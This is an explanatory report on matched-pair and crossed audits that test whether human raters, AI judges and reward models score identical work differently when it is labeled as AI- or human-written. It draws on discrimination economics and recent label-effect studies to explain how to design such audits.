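# Matched-pair audits for double standards toward work attributed to AI

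## What a matched-pair audit is and where it comes from

A matched-pair audit is an experiment for detecting unequal treatment. Researchers show evaluators two items that are identical, or as similar as possible, except for one attribute, and check whether the evaluators judge them differently. Sociologists and economists developed the method to study discrimination by race and sex in hiring and housing. Researchers now also use it to test whether people and AI systems judge work differently when they believe an AI produced it.

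Du, Liu and Xian (2026), in *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing*, had 214 university teachers mark the same course paper about online education. The paper came with a report from "AcademicCheck", an AI-detection program that the researchers had invented. Some copies also had sentences highlighted in red. Among teachers whose copies had no highlighting, the average mark was 73.3 out of 100 when the report put the AI content at 7%, and 60.6 when it put it at 87%. Both groups read the same text, so its wording cannot explain the gap of nearly 13 points. Each teacher marked only one version, assigned at random, so the gap is a difference between two comparable groups of teachers.

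A detector's percentage is an indirect authorship label. In this report, an authorship label is any statement shown to the evaluator about who or what produced the content, whether true or false. *The impact of text topic and assumed human vs. AI authorship* (Proksch, Schühle and colleagues, 2024) used a more direct label. Its 164 participants each read six short texts, each under a line attributing it either to ChatGPT or to a human author, chosen at random for each participant. ChatGPT had written all six, but participants rated the quality lower when the line named ChatGPT. The label effect is the change in score that a label causes by itself, with the content held fixed. A label effect may or may not amount to a double standard, which is the use of a different criterion or threshold for the same content because of a source that has no bearing on what the evaluator is judging.

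### From actors to application letters

The method exists because the more obvious ways of finding discrimination work badly. *The Use of Field Experiments to Study Mechanisms of Discrimination* (Keuschnigg and Wolbring, 2016) defines discrimination as unequal treatment based on characteristics, such as age, ethnicity or gender, that are irrelevant to the situation. Employers have good reason not to admit to it in a survey. Rejected applicants can report their suspicions, but they don't see the other applications. Statisticians can compare the wages or hiring rates of two groups and adjust for education and experience, but any remaining gap may come from things employers see in applicants that the data doesn't record.

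Research on AI-written work has the same problem. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), admissions officers gave markedly lower scores to essays that they thought were very likely AI-generated. But dull writing might cause both the low scores and the suspicion. The study adjusts for machine-generated measures of essay quality, whether the essay was actually AI-generated, and the applicant's background. These adjustments reduce the problem, but eliminating it requires an experiment in which the researcher decides which essays come under suspicion.

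Experimenters first ran matched-pair audits with people. Riach and Rich (2002), in *Field Experiments of Discrimination in the Market Place*, trace the technique to tests of racial discrimination that the sociologist W. W. Daniel published in 1968, in which matched pairs of actors applied for jobs and housing in England. In such a test, two people with equivalent invented histories approach the same employer, perhaps half an hour apart. In the British tests, the minority applicant always went first, so that if someone else took the job between the two visits, the result could not exaggerate discrimination.

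The testers were the weak point because any two people differ in ways that training cannot remove, and the testers knew the study's purpose. In 1969 another British sociologist, Robin Ward, objected that minority applicants might, consciously or not, try to prove that discrimination existed. More than twenty years later, critics raised the same objection to audits by the Urban Institute, a research organisation in Washington. Neumark (2012), in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*, recounts that the institute's testers heard about "the pervasive problem of discrimination" during their training.

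Written applications avoid the influence of such motives. In 1969 Roger Jowell and Patricia Prescott-Clarke began the first correspondence study by answering job advertisements with pairs of written applications. A correspondence study is an audit by post in which the paired applications are meant to differ only in a signal of group membership, such as a name. It measures a narrower outcome, since a letter can win an invitation to interview but not a job. The letters also could not be identical, because an employer who received the same letter twice would notice. Researchers therefore matched the qualifications and alternated the styles of letter between the groups, so that neither group always had the better one.

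In 2002 Riach and Rich surveyed experiments from ten countries, some conducted in person and some on paper. Neumark notes that US courts allow organisations that run such studies to file discrimination claims based on the evidence they collect.

### Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumés

The model case is *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004). Between July 2001 and May 2002, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 résumés from fictitious applicants. The jobs were in sales, administrative support, clerical work and customer service.

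The researchers used Massachusetts birth certificates to find first names that were far more common among White or among African-American babies. They then asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested, and dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively African-American in the records but which many people did not read that way. Such a check matters in any matched-pair audit. If employers do not pick up the signal of race from a name, a result of "no difference" is not evidence of how they treat race. The same problem would arise in an audit of AI authorship if readers overlooked the label.

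For a typical job advertisement, the researchers picked four résumés, two stronger and two weaker. They randomly assigned African-American-sounding names to one stronger and one weaker résumé, and used voice mailboxes to record which employers called back.

| | White-sounding names | African-American-sounding names |
|---|---|---|
| Résumés sent | 2,435 | 2,435 |
| Callback rate, all résumés | 9.65% | 6.45% |
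| Callback rate, weaker résumés | 8.50% | 6.19% |
| Callback rate, stronger résumés | 10.79% | 6.70% |

The overall gap of 3.2 percentage points means that an applicant with a White-sounding name could expect one callback for about every ten applications, and an applicant with an African-American-sounding name one for about every fifteen. Bertrand and Mullainathan estimated that a White-sounding name increased callbacks as much as eight more years of experience would. Because they varied résumé quality as well as names, they could also see that a better résumé noticeably helped applicants with White-sounding names, while the gain for applicants with African-American-sounding names was too small to distinguish from chance.

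The evidence comes from the total across employers, because the result for any one employer shows much less. For 83% of the advertisements, nobody called any of the applicants. About 8.4% of employers favoured the White-sounding names and 3.5% favoured the African-American-sounding ones, so a single lopsided result could easily have gone the other way.

The same résumé went out with a White-sounding name to some employers and an African-American-sounding name to others, so no employer saw it under both names. Random assignment made the two sets comparable, which means that even this model study matches its pairs only on average. It also has statistical faults that better matching would not fix. One arises if employers think unseen ability varies more widely in one group than in the other.

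### Evaluators and conditions

In an audit of work attributed to AI, the text replaces the applicant and an evaluator replaces the employer. The evaluator may be a human rater, an AI judge or a reward model. A human rater scores the work or picks the better of two pieces. An AI judge is a language model prompted to score or compare content, an approach often called "LLM-as-a-judge". Developers train a reward model on preference data, which records which of two responses people or other models preferred. The reward model then gives any new response a single number, which developers use to train other models or to select among their outputs.

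Whoever the evaluator is, the basic conditions are the same. In the blind condition the evaluator gets no authorship information. A true label matches the real author, and a flipped label reverses it. With texts from both kinds of author, the possibilities are these:

| Real author | No label | "Human" label | "AI" label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Blind | True | Flipped |
| AI | Blind | Flipped | True |

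Comparing scores along a row gives the label effect, because the text stays the same, while scores down a column come from different texts, which may differ in quality. An auditor who used only true labels could not separate the label effect from differences in quality, because every text labeled "AI" would be a different text from every one labeled "human". Flipping the labels solves this by putting both labels on the same text. The blind condition then helps show whether a gap between the two labels arises because one lowers the score, the other raises it, or both.

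*The human-authorship halo* (2025) tested people and 13 AI models in all three conditions, using literary passages by GPT-4 and by the French writer Raymond Queneau in translation. It measures bias as how much more often evaluators chose the AI's passages under flipped labels than under true ones. Many experiments are less complete. Proksch and colleagues filled only part of the table's second row. ChatGPT wrote all their texts, so its name was always the true label, and their main experiment had no blind condition.

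### What changes when the applicant is a text

The most obvious gain is that an auditor can use the same text for both halves of a pair and change only the line that names its author, whereas Jowell and Prescott-Clarke had to write two letters.

An auditor can also start afresh with an AI judge for each rating. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) asked three language models to rate the writing in four documents from 0 to 10, changing only the filename, from a neutral `Document.md` to versions such as `Document_from_Sergey.md` and `Document_from_ChatGPT.md`. Each request opened a separate conversation, so the models couldn't see their earlier marks. Every model scored every document under every name 152 times. A language model often gives the same text slightly different marks, and averaging repeated marks separates the effect of the name from that noise. The 10,944 marks cost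 about $36. By comparison, Bertrand and Mullainathan took about ten months to send fewer than half as many résumés.

The same approach works on long documents. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) took 150 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and rewrote only the section on how the authors used AI. They fitted each new statement into the space of the old one so that the rest of the page stayed in place. Six AI reviewers then produced 23,652 reviews, and each comparison was between versions of the same paper.

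A teacher who sees the same essay twice under different labels will probably remember it and guess the purpose of the experiment. Du and colleagues therefore showed each teacher only one version, so their comparison is between different teachers, who may vary in how strictly they mark regardless of the label. Unlike the employers in Bertrand and Mullainathan's older study, who were really hiring and didn't know they were being tested, Du's teachers were answering a questionnaire, and no student received the mark.

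An AI judge is easier to test under working conditions, because an auditor can send it the same instructions it gets in ordinary use. But the auditor also has to submit the text in the same way. In a small side test of one model and one document, Popov found that uploading the text as a file produced different marks, and a different label effect, than pasting it into the prompt.

### Where the scores count

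These evaluators already take part in decisions about people. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* reports that universities are exploring AI marking to relieve overworked staff. It also describes a study of 50 undergraduate essays in which one AI mark differed from the human mark by 40 points out of 100. According to Popov, leading economics journals have begun using an AI tool called Refine.ink for technical checks on papers before publication. Leysen and colleagues report that the AAAI-26 conference attached an AI-generated review to each of its 22,977 fully reviewed papers, and that the committee members deciding on the papers could read these reviews.

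AI developers use the same kinds of evaluator at a much larger scale. They use AI judges to rank competing models and filter training data, and reward models to help determine which behaviour training reinforces. One reason for relying on AI judges is a 2023 result, cited in *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026), that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as human evaluators agree with one another. An automated evaluator with high overall agreement can still consistently favour or penalise one kind of label, and it would repeat that bias in every comparison where the label appears.

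Labels are also becoming more common, partly because the law requires them. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required AI systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark their output in machine-readable form. People who use AI to create deepfakes, or text on matters of public interest, must also clearly disclose this. According to *Digital omnibus on AI*, a guide by the law firm Cobalt, generative systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking rule, a grace period that has now ended. The EU postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 but kept the substance of the transparency duties, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) notes.

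*欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report from the day the grace period ended, gives the maximum fine for unmarked output as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Systems that only assist with editing, without substantially changing the user's input, are exempt. Common technical standards for the marks are still in preparation.

A machine-readable mark becomes an authorship label only when a program detects it and shows the result to a reader, which will be easy once editors and teachers have such programs. Other labels come from authors. From 2027 every ICLR submission must contain a section on AI use, and Leysen and colleagues point out that such rules rest on the assumption that an honest statement will not hurt an otherwise sound paper. If evaluators mark down labeled work, they penalize only the authors who disclose. Many authors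 already seem not to disclose. Leysen and colleagues cite an estimate that in early 2025 about 40 journal papers showed statistical signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it.

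## When a difference in scores is a double standard

A label effect is a difference in scores. It is a double standard only if the evaluator changed the criterion or threshold for no relevant reason. An evaluator who holds everyone to one criterion may still give different scores because the source helps them estimate something they can't see clearly. The source may also be part of what they are judging.

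### Shifts, pass marks and flaws

Suppose raters give a batch of essays 7.5 on average under a "human" label and 6.5 under an "AI" label. They may have scored every essay one point lower under the "AI" label. But the averages would be the same if half the essays contained a false statistic, and raters gave the sound essays 8 under either label and the flawed ones 7 under the "human" label and 5 under the "AI" label. In that case, the raters penalized the same error more heavily when they thought an AI had made it.

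An editor might also use different pass marks, scoring stories identically under both labels but accepting human stories at 6 and AI stories only at 7. An auditor has to vary more than the label to tell these findings apart.

| Finding | What to vary besides the label | Telltale pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform shift | Quality, over the whole range | The same gap for good and bad texts |
| Different pass mark | Quality, in small steps around the cutoff | The same score but a different decision |
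| Different treatment of the same flaw | The flaw, present in one version of each text and absent from the other | The flaw costs more under one label |

A higher pass mark for AI stories is the easiest double standard to miss. Stories that deserve a 3 or a 9 get the same decision under either label, so only stories near the cutoff can show the difference. The auditor also needs both the score and the decision, because taking a point off AI stories leads to the same decisions as raising their pass mark by a point. Looking only at scores can also mislead, because a label can lower ratings without affecting other measures. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, had 654 participants assess a short story, and the AI label lowered their ratings but not the time they spent reading or the amount they would pay to finish it.

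Evaluators most clearly apply a different criterion when they treat the same flaw differently depending on the label. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) found that readers rated fallacious comments as more logical under a human label than under an AI label, but rated sound comments about the same. An apparently similar result in *The human-authorship halo* is harder to interpret. One exercise was a lipogram, a text that must avoid the letter "e". GPT-4's version used the letter nine times, while the translation of Queneau's never used it. AI judges chose GPT-4's version in 11 of 38 trials when the labels were correct and in 23 of 36 when they were reversed. Human participants chose it less often when the labels were reversed, in 6 of 33 trials compared with 12 of 31.

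The AI judges may have excused the fault in GPT-4's text because they thought a human wrote it, or they may have marked down Queneau's text because it now carried the AI label. Some may not have noticed the fault, since one praised GPT-4's text for "effectively omitting the letter 'e'". A cleaner test would add a corrected version of GPT-4's text and have judges score each version separately.

### Tastes, beliefs and standards for competence

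Economists have long argued over why employers treat equally qualified applicants differently. In Gary Becker's 1957 account of taste-based discrimination, the employer dislikes dealing with a group and will forgo some profit to avoid it. The alternative is statistical discrimination, in which the decision-maker uses a visible characteristic as a proxy for a relevant one they can't see (Fang and Moro, 2010, *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*). An employer who believes one group is less productive on average, and can't measure an applicant's productivity exactly, will treat otherwise identical applicants differently without disliking either group.

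*Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2019) offers a model that carries over well to texts, in which an evaluator estimates quality and says yes if the estimate exceeds a threshold. Discrimination by taste means using a different threshold for each group, while statistical discrimination means using the same threshold but holding different beliefs about the groups. The paper proves that any pattern of unequal decisions could come from taste alone, from beliefs alone or from endless mixtures of the two. A matched-pair audit that only compares labels can therefore establish unequal treatment but not its cause.

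Taste is a double standard whenever the source is irrelevant to the task, because the evaluator applies a different threshold to each source. It is not a double standard to use a correct belief about the source to estimate the quality the evaluator was asked to judge. A mistaken belief is an intermediate case, since the evaluator applies one standard but applies it wrongly, which lowers the text's score just as much as taste would.

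Treatment can be unfair even when an audit finds no double standard. Judging an essay by an accurate belief about the average AI essay is still unfair to a student whose essay is better than average. As Neumark points out, US employment law forbids employers to fill gaps in an application with assumptions about race or sex, so a correspondence study rightly counts taste and statistical discrimination together. A university could adopt the same rule for marking and tell examiners to ignore what they believe about AI essays in general.

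In sociology, Foschi (2006), in *On the Application-Files Design for the Study of Competence and Double Standards*, treats a competence standard as a norm about what someone must do before others conclude that they have an ability. There is a double standard when the requirement depends on who the performer is, for instance on their sex or ethnicity. Evaluators can agree that two performances were equally good and still attribute one to talent and the other to luck. The theory predicts that people of lower status will face the stricter requirement.

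To detect this kind of double standard, an auditor would have to ask whether the author understands the mathematics, as well as how good the proof is. The question about understanding is awkward with AI because one good answer may be weaker evidence of general ability from a program than from a person.

### A rater who learns from the label

How large a gap could a reasonable rater produce? Imagine one who marks essays out of 10 and believes that human essays average 7 and AI essays 6. Her reading is good but imperfect. Its reliability is 0.8, which means that 80% of the variation in her impressions reflects real differences in quality and the rest is noise. Fang and Moro set out the formula for her best estimate, which goes back to the economist Edmund Phelps in 1972:

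estimate = reliability × impression + (1 − reliability) × group average

Suppose an essay strikes her as an 8. If the label names a human, her estimate is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 7 = 7.8. If it names an AI, it is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 6 = 7.6. She should score identical texts 0.2 points apart. Her impression of the essay cancels out of the comparison, which leaves:

gap = (1 − reliability) × (difference between the group averages)

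So this rater, who has no dislike of AI at all, produces a uniform shift.

The formula also limits how large a gap in scores beliefs about quality can excuse. In Du and colleagues' experiment, a high AI percentage in the detector's report lowered the paper's score by nearly 13 points out of 100. With a reliability of 0.8, beliefs alone would explain that drop only if the teachers thought the suspect papers deserved over 60 points less on average. Even with a reliability of 0.5, the expected difference would have to be about 25 points. It seems more likely that many teachers were penalizing what they took to be misconduct.

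The example assumes that the rater judges both kinds of text equally well. If she doesn't, a gap can arise even when she expects the same average from both. Suppose she expects 6.5 from both, but her reliability is 0.8 for human essays and 0.6 for AI essays, because their fluency makes their quality harder for her to judge. The AI label then lowers her score for a good essay (one that strikes her as 8.5 gets 7.7 instead of 8.1) and raises it for a bad one (one that strikes her as 4.5 gets 5.3 instead of 4.9).

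*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) argues that a source label supplies a category but no evidence about the artifact itself, and that the category activates a stored idea of machines before the viewer has looked closely. This leaves little room for a rater who uses the label as evidence. The account may well describe what most people do, but the category is evidence to the extent that AI and human work really differ on average, and an auditor can check whether they do.

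### Two tests

The formula yields two predictions that a simple dislike of AI does not.

If the gap comes from the rater's expectations about AI work, it should shrink as checking gets easier. If she can consult two independent, equally reliable readings before she scores, instead of one, reliability rises from 0.8 to about 0.89 and the gap falls from 0.2 to 0.11. With four readings it falls to 0.06. If the gap comes from taste, meaning she just takes 0.2 points off AI work, it stays at 0.2. When both causes contribute, they can be separated. Suppose the gap is 0.3 at a reliability of 0.8 and 0.2 at a reliability of 0.9. Extending the line to perfect reliability leaves a gap of 0.1, which is the part due to taste.

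Bohren and colleagues prove that this approach isolates taste in their model, provided that the extra information is more of the same kind, such as five customer reviews instead of one. Adding a test score to a school record doesn't qualify, because the evaluator may think test scores are more informative about one group than about the other. The rater must also have the extra readings before she scores. Averaging many raters' finished marks reduces noise in the audit but doesn't remove the 0.2 already in each mark.

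Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, designed an experiment to test this prediction. Participants judged whether answers to economic questions were correct, believing that either human economists or AI chatbots had written them. Some questions were objective and others a matter of opinion, and aversion based on beliefs should have been weaker for the objective ones. Participants did not systematically favour the human answers, so there was no aversion to explain. A low opinion of AI's ability and a liking for AI could have cancelled each other out, but Antoniou saw no sign of that in the data.

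The other prediction is that the gap should match real base rates. If human essays of the relevant kind average one point more than AI essays, an accurate rater would produce a gap of 0.2. If the true difference is half a point, only 0.1 of that gap is justified, and the rest comes from error or taste. The auditor can tell error from taste by asking raters beforehand what averages they expect.

Ignoring evaluators' mistaken beliefs can lead to the wrong conclusion, as Bohren and colleagues showed with a hiring experiment. Participants acting as employers saw profiles of 20 workers who had answered a set of questions, and made each a wage offer without knowing their results. They offered Americans less than Indians, although the Americans had done, if anything, slightly better. The employers mistakenly expected the Americans to do much worse, and this explained most of the gap. Under the usual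 assumption that employers know the true averages, the gap would have looked like prejudice against Americans. When the employers learned the real averages, they changed their offers in the right direction. People who used false beliefs to cover a dislike would have less reason to change. Of 105 discrimination papers in leading economics journals from 1990 to 2018, Bohren and colleagues found only seven that tested for inaccurate beliefs.

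In an AI audit the rater could learn the true averages in the same way, but they are hard to measure. They have to come from the kinds of text the rater sees. Undergraduate essays from a current model and poems from a 2023 model have different averages, and a belief that was accurate two years ago may be wrong now. The averages can also result from earlier penalties. Kenneth Arrow argued in 1973 that if employers expect little of a group, its members have less reason to acquire skills, and the expectation comes true. Likewise, if reviewers mark down every paper that discloses AI use, researchers with good papers may stop disclosing it, and the remaining labeled papers would be worse.

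A rater can pass the base-rate test without being accurate, since a dislike of AI and an overestimate of its ability can add up to the right gap by accident. Failing the test is more informative, because it shows that the rater has either a preference for or against AI or a false belief.

### Whether authorship can be part of the work

Many people think the quality of a work depends partly on who made it, whereas the discussion so far has treated the author's identity as at most a clue to quality. Drawing on earlier research, *Beauty Is Human* (2026) lists what people seem to value in human work: effort, an authentic connection to a maker, and the experience and agency of a human mind. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026) also links lower ratings of AI-labeled creative writing to perceived authenticity. Sincerity and accountability belong on the list too. A promise, for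 example, means something because a person made it and can be held to it. If these things are part of what makes a work good, identical texts by different authors are different works, and an evaluator who scores them differently is being accurate.

The usual reply is that the stated criterion determines whether a difference in scores is a double standard. Authorship is irrelevant when the question is how clear the writing is, but relevant when the question is how much the writer cared. This is the better rule for an audit because the auditor can decide what would count as a double standard before seeing any results. Research on people also gives it some support. In *Assessing and Blocking Double Standards for Competence*, Foschi, Ndobo and Faure (2019) report that a specific question about competence often restrains double standards, while broader questions, such as those about "suitability",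 are more likely to allow them.

The instruction "Rate the quality of this story" is vague enough that a rater can count authenticity without violating it. Even a clearly stated criterion may be unjustified. An employer who openly advertises for men only is being consistent, but the criterion itself is objectionable. So an audit can establish whether evaluators kept to the standard they were given, but not whether that standard is justified.

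When a computer has checked a mathematical proof line by line, reliability in judging whether the proof is valid is practically perfect, so the formula gives an allowable gap of zero and any lower score for AI is a double standard. A reader may still ask whether the formal statement captures the theorem that people care about, but the text answers that too. Authorship matters only for other questions, such as who deserves a prize.

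A poem is a harder case because its meaning may depend on its speaker. If the criterion is only the quality of the verse, the rater has all the words, so beliefs about who wrote them should change the score only a little. *Beauty Is Human* cites research in which an AI label lowered ratings of artworks even among participants who said they could not tell the AI works from the human ones, which looks more like taste than inference. But a line about losing a child reads differently if nobody lost one. *The human-authorship halo* describes an experiment in which readers found identical metaphors more meaningful when they believed a famous poet, rather than a computer program, had written them. The organizers of a competition for "the best poem" should say whether they want the best words or the best expression of somebody's experience. If they want the experience, they would do better to make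 human authorship a condition of entry than to let each judge choose how much to deduct.

The case for counting authorship is strongest with a condolence letter, which is meant to show that the sender thought about the bereaved person. An AI label is evidence about whether they did, so a lower score for sincerity is reasonable. The inference is imperfect, since a grieving friend may use a chatbot because they can't find the words. Copenhagen Business School's *AI labels reduce social media engagement* is consistent with this, as it found that labels harmed emotional posts far more than informative ones. But a lower score for the letter's grammar because of the label would still be a double standard. An auditor can detect this by asking about sincerity and grammar separately.

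When medical advice is scored on whether it is correct and safe, the justified gap between human and AI advice depends on how well the reader can check it. A patient may be able to judge correctness and safety with a reliability of only 0.3, in which case an expected difference of one point justifies a gap of 0.7 points in the scores. A specialist with the clinical guidelines open should show almost no gap. If AI advice is right more often than the human advice on offer, the justified gap favours AI. Patients can question a doctor and complain to a regulator, which is a good reason to prefer relying on the doctor, but it doesn't make the same statement about a dose less true when it comes from AI.

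### Harshness to AI or leniency to humans

The blind condition matters because harshness to AI and leniency to humans call for different remedies. Raters might give a text 7 when it is labeled human and 6 when it is labeled AI. They are harsh to AI if they would give it 7 without a label, and lenient to humans if they would give it 6. In the second case, removing the AI label would not raise any scores, because the problem is inflated scores under the human label. In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, fallacious comments scored 3.35 out of 5 under the human label, 2.53 under the AI label and 2.40 with no label, so most of the gap was leniency to humans.

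*Know Your Author* (2026) illustrates what an auditor can miss without a blind condition. Readers rated short stories 4.72 on average under a human label, 4.52 under an AI label, and 4.37 with no label. Without the unlabeled stories, the results would have looked like a small penalty for AI. The differences were too small to distinguish from chance, but if they had been real, both labels would have raised the score.

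The unlabeled baseline also helps in interpreting equal scores under the two labels, which might mean that neither label affected the scores or that both shifted them by the same amount. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) included messages with no label, and neither the AI label nor the human label reliably changed how persuasive the messages were.

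When evaluators must choose between two texts, even a blind condition can't show whether labels made them harsher toward AI work or more lenient toward human work. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024), raters slightly preferred the AI texts when they saw no labels, and labels shifted their choices toward whichever text was marked "Human Generated." Three raters judged each pair, and every vote gained by one text was lost by the other, so the human label's gain equals the AI label's loss. To find out which label caused the shift, an auditor has to collect a separate score for each text.

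Raters in the blind condition also make assumptions about who wrote the text. The rater in the worked example might think an unlabeled essay is equally likely to come from either source and expect an average of 6.5. She would then give an essay that struck her as an 8 about 7.7, halfway between her two labeled scores. If she assumed nearly all unlabeled essays were human, she would give it almost 7.8, and the AI label would seem to account for the whole gap between her labeled scores, even though her beliefs about the two groups had not changed. It helps to ask blind raters at the end who they thought wrote the text.

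### Standards that favour AI

The definition also covers double standards that favour the AI. Foschi's theory ties the strictness of a standard to the performer's status, and many people would give a machine higher status in arithmetic or data processing. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people reviewed annotations suggested by an AI. Those with a favourable view of AI let more of its errors stand. Sceptics made more corrections, including some to annotations that were already right, but were more accurate overall. The study compared people with different attitudes, not different labels, so it suggests a softer standard for AI but doesn't prove one. Proving it would require showing reviewers the same wrong annotation under a human label and an AI label.

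Low expectations can also raise the scores of work attributed to AI. A judge who calls a mediocre sonnet impressive "for a computer" is using an easier standard, and sociologists have described the same leniency toward low-status people as a "reverse" double standard. The same judge may still apply a harsh standard when deciding whether to publish the sonnet, and reject it, so an audit should record the decision along with the score.

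People may even favour AI and punish it in the same task. *Beauty Is Human* cites research in which people welcomed algorithmic advice in some domains but quickly abandoned it after seeing it make a mistake. An audit would therefore find a double standard in AI's favour if it used only sound advice, and might find the reverse if it used only faulty advice.

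## Building the pairs and wording the labels

Once the criterion is fixed, the auditor has to build presentations that differ only in the stated author. That means choosing the texts, wording the labels and deciding which presentations each evaluator sees.

### Three ways to compare

The simplest audit puts the same text under two labels, as Proksch and colleagues did. But if every text comes from an AI, as theirs did, the result may not hold for human writing. Raters may find an AI label easier to believe on a text that an AI wrote.

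The choice of the second label also changes what the audit measures. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), half of a sample of UK adults saw an article labeled as AI-generated, and the other half saw the same article with no label. This design estimates how a disclosure rule would affect articles that now carry no label. It doesn't compare how readers treat AI work and human work, because those who see the unlabeled article may already suspect that AI wrote it.

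A crossed design, also called a two-by-two, uses texts by both kinds of author and puts each one under both labels. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Label Effects*, had 40 people rate how far they trusted answers to health questions. Human professionals had written some of the answers and OpenAI's GPT-4o the others. The average scores out of 5 were:

| Real author | "Human" label | "AI" label |
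|---|---|---|
| Human professional | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| GPT-4o | 3.92 | 3.78 |

The AI label lowered trust by similar amounts for both sets of answers, 0.11 points for the human ones and 0.14 for GPT-4o's. Readers also trusted GPT-4o's answers more than the human ones under either label. If the researchers had used only true labels, they would have compared 3.67 for the human answers with 3.78 for GPT-4o's and concluded that readers slightly favoured AI.

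The crossed design can also reveal an interaction, where the size of the label effect depends on who really wrote the text. Interactions are hard to interpret if the AI texts differ in quality from the human ones, since the label might matter more for good texts. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) dealt with this by matching on quality. Ten language models each assembled sets of story elements from a shared list, then scored all the sets without labels. The researchers paired a model's own set with another model's only if the first model had scored them within 0.25 points of each other on a seven-point scale, and within one point on each of four criteria. They then showed it both sets under both labels, "your own selection" and "another language model". The label shifted scores by 0.43 points, while the real source made a difference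 of only 0.02.

That second number is a check on the matching. Auditors who match texts by score need such a check because scores are noisy. If a judge usually rates its own work higher, one of its own texts that ties with a rival's may have received a low score by chance, and would score higher than the rival's if the judge scored it again.

The remaining option is to show two labeled texts side by side and ask which is better, as *The human-authorship halo* did with passages by GPT-4 and Queneau. This suits an evaluator whose job is to choose, such as an AI judge that ranks models. But it doesn't show which of the two labels moved the choice, and it makes the size of the bias hard to measure. Suppose an AI label lowers a text's score by 0.1 points, and the judge's comparison of two texts has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. If the texts are equally good, the judge picks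 the AI's text 31% of the time when the labels are true and 69% when they are swapped. If the human text is 0.6 points better, the judge almost never picks the AI's text either way. The same bias changes how often the judge picks the AI's text by 38 percentage points in the first case and by less than one in the second.

This may partly explain a result in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025). False labels shifted results by up to 50 percentage points when AI judges voted for the best blog post on a topic, but by at most 12 when the same judges scored each post separately.

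An auditor who needs side-by-side choices can learn more from them by allowing ties. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, measured how often a judge declares a tie between two unlabeled texts that are effectively the same. If the auditor put different labels on two such texts, any consistent preference would have to come from the labels. In most audits, though, a crossed design with separate scores is better, because it includes the one-text comparison and the auditor can still work out from the scores which text would have won.

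### Choosing the texts

An evaluator who recognises a text may know that its label is false. Queneau's exercises date from 1947, so *The human-authorship halo* asked its human participants whether they knew the book. About 8% had read it and another 23% had heard of it, and excluding those who knew it did not change the conclusion. The question is less useful with an AI judge, which may have been trained on the book without being able to report it. Popov avoided the problem by using texts that had never been online, and recorded a digital fingerprint of each file so that anyone can later check that the file is unchanged.

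In a crossed design, the auditor also has to be sure who wrote each text. Old writing is certainly human, but it is more likely to be in a model's training data. Using texts written after the model was trained avoids that problem, but their authors may have used a chatbot. Commissioning short texts from writers who work under supervision solves both problems, at some expense.

Texts should also leave room for scores to rise or fall. If an essay gets 9.8 out of 10 with no label, a favourable label can hardly raise the score. Popov reports choosing texts that were not very good. Evaluators can cause the same problem by using too little of the scale. In Chae and colleagues' experiment, two of the ten judges put at least 81% of their ratings on two neighbouring scores for every criterion. A small pilot without labels will identify such texts and judges.

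Using many texts is better than having a judge score a few texts many times. Extra repetitions make the auditor surer about those texts, but a label can raise one text's score and lower another's, so the auditor can infer little about the next hundred texts from four. After the four-document filename study, Popov ran a follow-up with 90 texts and only 12 repetitions per label.

Length and format need matching too. Sun and colleagues told GPT-4o to keep to the length and layout of the professionals' answers, and had experts check the result. *The human-authorship halo* compared its human and AI passages after the fact and found an average difference of only nine words, but some pairs differed much more. For the exercise "Feminine", the human version has 432 words and GPT-4's has 135. A rater who equates length with effort would notice that difference in a side-by-side choice. Auditors should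 therefore match length and format within each pair, not only across the two collections.

A label effect measured on one text doesn't depend on this matching, because the same text appears under both labels. Matching matters when the auditor compares texts that people and AI actually wrote, and it helps make both labels believable. Readers may also respond to invented facts instead of style, so *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), a study of news writing, checked its AI texts for factual consistency.

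Auditors can match texts too closely. In a second experiment with research proposals, Chae and colleagues had one language model rewrite every proposal in a uniform style. This was harmless because AI models had written all the proposals, but in an audit with human texts, it would leave no purely human texts to compare.

### Wording the labels

The two labels should differ only in the kind of author. The original labels in *The human-authorship halo* were "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and "AI-generated, written by GPT-4". The first names a celebrated author, so a preference for it could be a preference for Queneau rather than for human authors. The second uses the less flattering verb "generated". The researchers later tried "Human-authored" and "AI-authored" on AI judges, and the judges still favoured the human label, but it's easier to start with the symmetrical pair.

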